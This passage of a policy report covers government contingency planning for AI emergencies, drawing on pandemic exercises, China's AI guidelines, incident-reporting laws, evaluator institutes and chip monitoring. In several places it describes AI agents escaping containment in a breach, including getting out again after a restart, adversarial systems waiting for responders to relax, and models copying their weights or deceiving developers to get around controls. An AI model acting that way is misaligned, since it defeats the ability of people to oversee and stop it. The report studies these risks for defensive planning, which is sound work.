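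In March 2020 officials called the playbook's advice dated (KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020)). They also said they were following a strategy from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Diamond and Toosi could not establish whether the government had overlooked the playbook or rejected it, according to Raw Story's *National Security Council gave Trump a 69-page pandemic plan three years ago* (2020). In May the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, said the playbook had been replaced by two more detailed documents, a 2018 pandemic action plan and the report on a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion.

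A new administration is entitled to replace its predecessor's plan, but the second document cited in this defence criticises the first. The exercise report found that the 2018 plan, like a related one from 2017, did not set out how the government would organise itself with HHS in charge.

### Crimson Contagion

HHS ran the main exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Participants joined the scenario 47 days after that case, when forecasts were for 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the US.

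HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes problems at every level:

- **Authority:** HHS was supposed to lead, but it had no way to assign tasks to other departments.
- **Money:** HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and would have to ask Congress for it.
- **Supplies:** the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and imports would not fill the gap.
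- **Information:** HHS and the disaster agency, FEMA, used different computer systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House.
- **Schools:** states were reluctant to close schools on CDC advice before they knew that federal emergency money was coming. Chicago's health department put the cost of closures there at about $40 million a week.

Fixing some of these problems required action by Congress or years of factory building, but others were trivial. For example, many state press officers missed the national coordination calls because HHS and the CDC didn't have their contact details.

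HuffPost, citing The New York Times, wrote that the administration did little about many of the lessons. HHS finished the report only in January 2020, which left little time to act on it. But participants had seen the problems in August, and some fixes, such as putting together a contact list, would have taken less than five months. The government then had to improvise in the areas where the exercise had exposed problems. For example, participants had been unsure whether the main disaster relief law covered a pandemic. President Trump used it anyway in March 2020, and FEMA took over coordination from HHS a few days later.

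### Exercise Cygnus and the British strategy

In October 2016, more than 900 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic that started in the pandemic's seventh week. The report found that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as Peters noted in The MJ, a local government magazine. The government withheld the lessons from local councils, which would have to carry out much of any response, and published the report only in October 2020.

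After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation that helped Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. But the government put planning for a no-deal Brexit ahead of the exercise's other recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*.

Cygnus was also testing a response to the wrong kind of emergency. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed flu. Half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die without effective treatment. For 67 million people, that comes to

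67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) points out that the strategy aimed to "cope with" up to 315,000 deaths in the first 15 weeks rather than prevent them. Under that strategy, being well prepared meant being able to manage the bodies and the strain on hospitals.

Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". A 2005 report on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to many countries in 2003, had already found that contact tracing and quarantine could control it without a vaccine or a rapid test. Britain reserved these methods for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Its new specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds in total, and nobody planned how to trace contacts or isolate people nationally. Before COVID-19, no exercise had covered mass testing,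 mass contact tracing or lockdowns (City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*). The government therefore had no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown or what to expect from one.

Planning for flu can't be the whole explanation. The American playbook named the right family of viruses and also went unused. The British strategy was presented as adaptable to diseases like SARS, but Matt Hancock, the health secretary, found it "woefully inadequate" in 2020 and dropped it instead of adapting it. By then, no one had updated it for over eight years. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested that such documents should have an expiry date, and Hallett agreed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also calls on governments to publish the findings of every exercise within three months, unless national security prevents it, along with a plan for acting on them.

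Christopher Wormald, then the top civil servant at the health department, told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period". He now preferred flexible capabilities that officials could combine to suit whatever disease appeared.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea had such capabilities because it had handled an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, badly in 2015. A traveller brought in the virus, which spread mostly in hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. Afterwards the government changed the law so that in an emergency regulators could quickly authorise a test that had not gone through full approval. It also gave investigators access to phone location and card payment records for contact tracing.

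On 17 December 2019, before anyone in Seoul knew about the new virus, Korean health officials held a tabletop exercise in which a family returns from China with an unknown pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed cases in the country, they called in about 20 medical companies and promised fast approval for a working test. Regulators authorised the first test on 4 February.

The US authorised its first test on the same day, also under an emergency power. But that test, which came from the CDC, at first didn't work properly in many laboratories, and hospital laboratories needed emergency authorisation for tests of their own until regulators relaxed the rule on 29 February. Both countries had the legal power, but Korea had also worked out how to use it to bring in many manufacturers, while the American rules delayed laboratories that were ready to help.

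After SARS in 2003, Taiwan built a permanent national command centre for health emergencies. Its law allows the commander of an epidemic response to direct other ministries, a power that HHS lacked in the Crimson Contagion exercise. Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December 2019 and activated the epidemic command on 20 January, a day before the island's first confirmed case. Within about a week, they had linked travel records to health insurance records so doctors could see which patients had been to the affected areas.

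These arrangements had drawbacks. Korean authorities published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours could sometimes identify the patients. Taiwan was slow to vaccinate old people, and most of its COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, after it stopped trying to keep the virus out. It had prepared more thoroughly for the start of the emergency than for its end, much as Japanese officials had planned better for a short evacuation than for a long one.

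### The preparedness ranking

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a Washington nonprofit), Johns Hopkins University and the research arm of The Economist's publisher produced the index.

| | Score out of 100 (rank) | Confirmed COVID-19 deaths per million by the end of 2020, approximate |
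|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 (1st) | 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 (2nd) | 1,100 |
| South Korea | 70.2 (9th) | 18 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 (35th) | 5 |
| Taiwan | Not included | 0.3 |

Several early studies found that countries with higher scores on the index had more deaths, and critics called it useless or worse. Its defenders replied that it measures what a country has, which a government may fail to use, and that high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of who died. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues adjusted for age and differences in death records, and found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality, although the US did far worse than expected from its score. Nuzzo had helped to create the index, so she had a stake in the result. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* had also adjusted for age, and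 found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. Trust in government and in other people was a better predictor of infections.

The index is probably of some use for comparing countries in general, but of very little use for comparing two rich ones. The US came first overall despite ranking 175th for access to healthcare, so a single total can hide a serious weakness. Hallett objects that British ministers could take comfort from the ranking when the country was prepared only for what the 2011 strategy covered.

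### The international alarm

The WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. The director-general decides after hearing a committee of experts. A declaration lets the WHO issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and infection control, but governments can ignore them.

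The WHO's emergency committee split on 22 and 23 January 2020 over whether COVID-19 was an emergency. It asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert, because the only options were a full emergency or nothing. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China. Many governments did little until 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, although that word had no legal effect at the time. An independent panel later described February 2020 as a lost month.

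Governments amended the regulations in June 2024 to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It covers an infectious disease that already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four more conditions:

- It is spreading widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
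- It requires rapid and fair international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries. The US had rejected them that July.

The new level gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, and its "high risk" wording means the WHO can declare it before hospitals fill up. But it is the highest level of alert, and the committee in January 2020 had wanted a lower one. Negotiators discussed adding a lower level but left it out. An early alert that is easy to declare, like the "unusual event" class at nuclear plants, would have helped more.

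### Used and unused plans

The arrangements that worked in 2020 had someone responsible for them. Taiwan's command had a building, a commander and powers over other ministries, and Korean regulators had a procedure that was part of their ordinary job. By contrast, the office responsible for the American playbook had since been reorganised, and no minister had asked for a review of the British strategy in years.

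The playbooks also consisted mostly of steps people could take against any disease, such as approving a test or tracing contacts. The only product of Cygnus that clearly saved time was a similarly general draft law, which ministers could adapt in days.

Four countries are too few to show which of these features mattered most. South Korea and Taiwan had frightening outbreaks in recent memory, which made politicians attentive and the public willing to cooperate, so they might have done well even with weaker institutions. The evidence on testing is more direct. South Korea approved its first test a week after the meeting, and that speed depended on a rule written after MERS.

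A government preparing for AI emergencies could copy that rule fairly cheaply. It could approve several outside evaluators now and settle their contracts and model access, so they could start verifying a warning the day it arrives. It could also fix the main defect of the 2016 playbook by adding one sentence that requires a named official to carry out the listed steps within a day of each trigger or explain in writing why not.

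## Government contingency plans for an AI emergency

China has published emergency guidelines specifically for AI services. Judging by public documents, the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia would rely mostly on plans for cyberattacks and general crisis procedures. Any of these governments may also have secret plans.

### China's plan and guidelines

In February 2025 China's leadership issued a new National Emergency Response Plan for disasters of every kind (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). The plan sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades of severity, from "general" to "especially major". Warnings have four levels, coded blue, yellow, orange and red, and the national response also has four levels.

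China's emergency plan mentions AI safety alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, in a long list of things officials should monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, but one phrase is weak evidence, and the plan's list of emergencies leaves AI out. That list does include cybersecurity and data security incidents, for which the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response. If someone used an AI model to start an epidemic, the health commission would presumably lead the medical response, but the plan doesn't say who would deal with the model.

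Some of the plan's general rules would help anyway. Officials have to immediately report anything that could grow into a major emergency, even if it doesn't yet meet the grading criteria. They should raise the response level decisively for unlikely but very dangerous events. The plan also holds officials accountable for failing to update or rehearse their own plans. A similar rule might have kept Britain from neglecting its 2011 pandemic strategy for years.

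TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued emergency-response guidelines for AI in September 2025. They apply to companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots, and to the departments that handle incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories of incident. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* groups them into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks.

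An incident's severity level depends on the importance of the affected service or data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be Level 1, the most serious. A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2. Companies report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and Level 4 incidents routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

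| Phase | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Sets up a response team, writes plans for each type and level of incident, trains and holds drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watches what goes into and comes out of the model, with automatic alerts |
| Response | Assesses the incident, activates the plan, suspends or retrains the model if necessary, tests the service before restoring it |
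| Review and improvement | Audits what happened and updates the plan |

These procedures are sensible for a leak or a hacked chatbot. Concordia AI notes that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't cover loss of control. A separate Chinese framework includes that risk, but it isn't binding. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

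OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, though the state already controls these organisations.

### Cyber plans that mention AI

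| Government | Plan or procedure | Written for | Who leads or receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | National Cyber Incident Response Plan, 2016 | Cyberattacks | The FBI investigates, Homeland Security helps protect networks |
| US | AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, 2025 | Cyber incidents involving AI | CISA, the cybersecurity agency, through voluntary reports |
| UK | Six categories of cyber incident | Cyberattacks | National Cyber Security Centre, with ministers for the worst cases |
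| EU | Cyber crisis blueprint, 2025 | Large cyberattacks | Member states and EU bodies together |
| EU | AI Act and its Code of Practice, 2025 | AI models | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Australia | Cyber response plan, within a general crisis framework | Cyberattacks | National Cyber Security Coordinator |

A cyber plan suits a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which requires responders to secure the network and trace the intruder. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Officials could handle much of the response to that attack with existing procedures.

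Cyber response plans are a much worse fit if a model teaches someone to make a pathogen, because there may be no intrusion for a cyber agency to find. Even when a network is involved, Somani and colleagues caution that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system that people have lost control of.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their cyber response playbooks. That should help cyber teams find the right AI specialists, but it doesn't provide the federal response plan that The Future Society found missing.

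Britain's 2023 National Risk Register discussed AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge rather than a sudden emergency. This matters because Chatham House suggests using risk registers to help define the conditions that activate emergency powers. Gruetzemacher also points to a 2026 paper by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, on gaps in how the British government handles loss of control over AI. Burnham now plans to chair a Cabinet committee on AI, which would at least make clear who is responsible for the subject.

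The EU has the most developed rules for reporting dangerous models. Under its Code of Practice, developers report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They also estimate when they might build models beyond their highest current risk tier, so that officials can prepare. The AI Act adds some legal power, but the rules don't specify who would coordinate hospitals, cloud companies and 27 national governments during an emergency.

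In the United States, California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both deadlines are longer than the 13 hours in which Hugging Face suffered much of its damage, so a government plan that starts when the developer's report arrives could easily start after the worst of the damage.

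### What a plan should contain

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues focused on how a government would learn of a danger, suggesting measures such as a hotline and inspectors. Later work covers in more detail what officials should do once they know.

Government contingency plans for an AI emergency first need to define the emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found that the definitions differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people can regain control. Definitions from other industries don't help much, because "loss of control" can mean unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity and can mean a skid in the car industry.

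The definition of loss of control determines whether a contingency plan is activated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude the Hugging Face breach. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers the breach, but also a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. Officials using the first definition would probably act too late, while those using the second would constantly have to treat minor errors as emergencies.

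Severity levels remove the need to fit every incident into one definition. Stix and colleagues rate incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop, then sort them into three degrees of severity. Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they justify.

| Scale | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation: some harm, fairly easy to contain | Bounded loss of control: great harm, containable at a high cost | Strict loss of control: permanent, such as human extinction |
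| Gruetzemacher | Class 0: measures within a single facility | Class 1: restrictions on critical infrastructure | Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher's scale is more useful to someone who has to act, because each level corresponds to a type of measure. He considers a class of measures justified when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. Officials should apply this rule to the damage they expect, because waiting for the losses to occur would repeat the error of the pandemic bonds, which paid out only after enough people had died. China's scale has a similar weakness if companies grade an incident by its losses so far, although the national plan's rule on early reporting partly corrects for it.

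The plan also has to name a lead with power over the other departments. The American health department lacked such power in the Crimson Contagion exercise. Choosing a lead is harder for AI because an emergency could begin as a cyberattack and turn into a disease outbreak. A plan could name one department to lead on the first day and state when it hands over to another. Chatham House proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role as technical authorities. That seems right for advice, but institutes set up to test models aren't obvious candidates to direct police forces and power companies.

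Officials need contacts at developers and cloud companies, and Chatham House adds energy and telecoms firms. Each contact should be someone who answers at night and can order a shutdown. Somani and colleagues also recommend that governments track computing resources and protect employees who report dangers, which would help if a company's contact plays down the problem.

AI companies also have plans, but with different aims. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams consider a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable.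 Officials should ask to see the operational part of the companies' plans before relying on it.

Under China's plan, officials should first issue a brief public statement, then release verified facts, and normally hold a press conference within 24 hours. This order makes sense for AI emergencies because it can take days to work out who is responsible, as it did after the Hugging Face breach. In an early statement, officials can tell people which services to disconnect without guessing whose AI is attacking them.

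Recovery needs rules for ending the emergency and for learning from it. Under China's plan, whoever starts the response also ends it. That makes responsibility clear, but it leaves the decision with the official who may be most afraid of lifting restrictions too soon. The plan also uses investigation findings to assign blame. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends blameless reviews instead, because engineers are more candid when they don't risk punishment. A government could get some accountability and some candor by having one team study the causes and another decide on penalties, provided the first team doesn't share its interviews with the second.

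### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher's framework depends on whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, the danger comes from how systems interact, as when many AI agents compete for electricity or money. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the danger, so he recommends automatic interruptions that people can reset quickly.

An adversarial system, meaning one trying to stay outside human control, may wait for responders to relax. Each step of the recommended escalation therefore stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Restoring the network before then would undo their progress.

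This distinction is useful for planning, but responders have to know which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he hasn't explained how they would recognise it. This could be hard. In one of his scenarios, AI systems embedded throughout a country's infrastructure start to coordinate in a way that looks hostile, although none of them intends anything.

OpenAI's experience suggests that responders may not learn in time what kind of incident they face. After the outage in July 2026, staff rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, which is roughly what Gruetzemacher would advise for an accident. The agents then got out again. The people in charge hadn't understood the clues from May. Even in hindsight, how to classify the incident is debatable, since an agent can get past a barrier to finish a task without trying to escape anyone's control.

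Staff should usually start by isolating the system quickly, whether it is malfunctioning or resisting. A monitor can do this automatically if the interruption would do little harm. The difference between malfunction and resistance becomes important when staff consider restarting the system.

Suppose that keeping a system isolated for another week costs $40 million, and that restarting an adversarial system would cause $2 billion of damage. By the cost-loss rule, staff should keep the system isolated if the chance that it is adversarial exceeds 2%, assuming a week's investigation would show whether it is. After a breach like OpenAI's, few people could honestly put the chance below 2%. A sensible default would therefore be to treat the incident as an accident when stopping the system, but to assume the system is adversarial when deciding how to restart it.

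That default works only while the problem is confined to machines that somebody can isolate. If an adversarial system has spread widely, a partial interruption may warn it without stopping it, and a complete one would hurt the public. Gruetzemacher would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level before a widespread shutdown, but doubts that such evidence would arrive quickly. Planners can make this decision a little less terrible by reducing the harm a shutdown would cause. Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food supplies, medicines and backup power, because leaders will be more willing to act if they know people can get through a shutdown.

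### Agreements drafted in advance

One government can't easily contain a model with copies in several countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) observe that no working criteria exist for when a country should raise an AI incident with other countries. They propose a common framework so that governments would raise the alarm at similar points but still choose their own responses.

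Governments could also draft the agreements they would need. Chatham House sets three conditions for a draft that is ready to use:

- Countries have already settled its scope, main obligations and wording, and in general terms how they would enforce it.
- It comes in separate parts, so they can adopt the ones that suit the crisis.
- Existing bodies can monitor and enforce it.

Its main example, the 2016 agreement on refrigerant gases, is encouraging but was a somewhat easier case, because countries were amending a treaty that had worked for decades and faced no sudden emergency. A closer parallel is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Their negotiators could draw on guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before. Five months is very fast for a treaty but was far too late for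 Chernobyl itself, so drafts mainly speed up the rules for the next emergency.

During an AI emergency, governments need arrangements that already operate. Chatham House recommends teams of technical experts from allied countries and private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. International organisations can also prepare without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

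The United States and China agreed to start talks on AI safety at a summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". A channel would still be useful at the start of a crisis, but officials who received a warning through it would need someone who could tell them whether it was real.

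### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency. The compact's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

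The compact could help by making it normal for governments to tell one another about AI incidents, and it would include the countries where most of the leading developers are based. But G20 agreements aren't usually legally binding, so it would not give any official the power to stop a model. The checks would also be limited by the available methods, which Britain's own AI Security Institute says have "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported.

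Britain could make the compact more useful in an emergency by attaching a short technical annex. It might contain a shared severity scale, a deadline for warning other governments, and a contact in each country available day and night. Officials could agree on these without settling how strictly to regulate AI, and could start testing the contacts within weeks.

### Whether a plan creates false confidence

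A plan for an unfamiliar crisis can do harm if it makes ministers believe they are ready. Britain's pandemic strategy and high preparedness ranking had that effect before COVID-19. An AI plan written now would probably describe something like the Hugging Face breach, but the next emergency may be nothing like it.

Supporters of planning can reply that many preparations are useful in any kind of emergency. Responders will need to reach developers, preserve evidence and know who can call a meeting, whether the danger is a cyberattack or a weapon. Concordia AI makes a similar case for China's guidelines, expecting that companies could later use the same procedures for incidents more dangerous than those the guidelines describe.

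The reply is more convincing for contacts than for roles. A phone number for the night manager at a cloud company is useful in almost any AI emergency, but a cyber agency may be the wrong leader for a biological one. Planners can limit the false confidence by listing what each plan assumes, such as a cooperative developer, a known location for the model and a working internet, and what to do if an assumption fails. For example, a crisis team that expects to meet by video call needs another way to talk if the AI has attacked the network.

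## The years needed to build monitoring and technical staff

A government can write a contingency plan in months, but the plan depends on people who can receive a warning, understand it and check whether it is true. Hiring those people takes much longer. Reporting deadlines are among the quickest parts to set up, because they only require a law and an office to send the reports to.

### Reporting deadlines and who receives the reports

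| Rule | Takes effect | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
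| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

These deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so any time spent detecting it adds to the delay. If OpenAI had learned of the Hugging Face attack only on the day it disclosed its role, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 5 August, more than three weeks after the break-in ended.

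OpenAI might not have had to report the breach in California. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Other harm is reportable if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue for weeks about whether the breach met that condition. With a lower threshold, officials would also learn about near misses.

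California also requires large developers to send its emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, even if no incident has occurred. This requirement is the most useful part of the law for early warning, but at the pace METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons grow by almost 80% between summaries.

The offices differ in what they can do with a report. California's office can pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, and from 2027 it publishes a yearly anonymised summary. It can't inspect a model or order anyone to stop using it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but penalising a developer for hiding an incident doesn't end the incident. New York's office can write rules and study the developers, but it can't order anyone to stop using a model either.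 The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can then restrict the model.

An emergency office is a sensible place to report a flood, but its duty officer may not know what to do with a report that a model has copied its weights to an unknown server. Unless someone with the right training is on call, a report that meets the 24-hour deadline is likely to wait until someone can act on it.

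### Seeing models before release

Evaluators who already know a model can verify a warning about it much faster. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before their public release and works with their developers on safeguards. It relies on the developers' cooperation because British law doesn't oblige them to hand over unreleased models.

The American arrangement is also voluntary. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness. They want the White House science office to draft a plan now for compulsory information sharing and dangerous-capability tests, in case the voluntary system fails. That is a good use of advance planning, but the plan would need its own trigger. Compulsory testing could, for example, start if a leading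 developer releases a model without giving government evaluators an agreed minimum time to test it.

In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration hasn't explained how it will check whether they comply, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Pre-release access also comes too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face breach mainly involved an internal research model, so evaluators would have needed access during development to catch it, and would probably have had to work inside the company.

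### Tracking computing power

Governments could also monitor AI chips. Egan and colleagues report that about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and that private companies own almost 94% of the American share. A law covering those companies would therefore apply to most of the world's large training runs.

The possible measures differ greatly in how long they would take to build:

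- **Reports from developers** take months. The 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports on the largest training runs. The next president revoked the order in January 2025, so the system disappeared even faster than it had appeared.
- **Reports from cloud companies** take longer, because the companies have to check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 and still hadn't finished it a year later.
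- **Location checks** could work on many existing chips. A computer at a known address sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law.
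- **New monitoring hardware** takes years. It would record what a chip has been doing in a form that the owner can't easily falsify.

Monitors built into new chips take time to develop, and then more time to cover most of the world's AI computing power. Suppose designing the chip and bringing it into mass production takes three years, and total computing power then doubles every year, with the monitor in every new chip. If nobody retires the old chips, they still supply half of all computing power after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. A project that started today would therefore take about six years to cover seven eighths of the total, and someone avoiding the monitors could still use the rest.

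Like a compute threshold, chip monitoring can only show evaluators where to look, so it increases the demand for evaluators. The model behind the Hugging Face breach wasn't unusually large, so chip monitoring wouldn't have singled it out.

### Three government institutes

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | Announced November 2023 | 2024 |
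| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | A little over 20 in 2025 | Over 125 in 2025, with more than 140 planned |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |

The British institute (AISI) is the best evidence of how fast a government can hire. In June 2023 the government appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead the taskforce that became the institute. He found one full-time frontier AI researcher in the whole department. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and passed 100 in 2025. Reaching that size took about two years, with the prime minister's backing and a design that AISI describes as like a startup inside government.

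HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million. Spent over three years, that would raise its yearly budget by about two thirds.

The American centre began within weeks of the British institute and is still tiny, with a budget that ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It started as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

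Congress has considered giving the centre more. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap makes little sense for an office that may have to grow quickly, and Congress can control the cost through the budget.

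The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then the head of the centre's parent agency has run it on top of his main job. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Those three would be about one in seven of the centre's staff if it still had just over 20.

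Supporters of closer White House ties hope they will bring the centre more prominence and money. Closer ties could also shorten the time between a test result and a decision. Critics worry that officials could soften the findings to please the industry, and the centre has already stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In an emergency, an evaluator's main job is to establish whether a danger is real, and people will be slower to accept its answer if they suspect political interference. The centre can support fast decisions and maintain trust if it briefs the White House immediately and publishes its findings, minus dangerous details, on a fixed schedule.

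The EU figure overstates capacity for this purpose, because the AI Office also promotes AI in European industry and coordinates the rest of the AI Act. Only some of its staff work on the safety of the most capable models. It could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026, about two and a half years after the Commission created it.

These histories suggest that a government starting almost from nothing needs about two years to build a team of 100. If the United States began in January 2027 at the British pace, it would reach that size around January 2029. At the doubling time METR measured, models' time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over those two years. That growth rate may not last, but even at the old seven-month doubling time they would grow about elevenfold.

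### The network that listens for nuclear tests

Some monitoring systems take decades to build. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Most of the stations measure ground shaking, and the rest detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

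| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | An international group of scientists starts to design a shared earthquake-monitoring network |
| 1984–1995 | The group runs three worldwide trials |
| 1996 | The treaty opens for signature |
| 2000 | The first stations receive certification |
| October 2006 | With little more than half the network certified, 22 seismic stations detect North Korea's first nuclear test |
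| May 2009 | 61 seismic stations detect the second test |
| February 2013 | 94 seismic stations detect the third |
| Mid-2020s | More than 300 of the 337 facilities have certification |

Scientists spent 20 years working out how to build the network before governments agreed on it, and ten years after the agreement it was about half finished. A global system for verifying AI agreements is therefore unlikely to appear soon after a summit.

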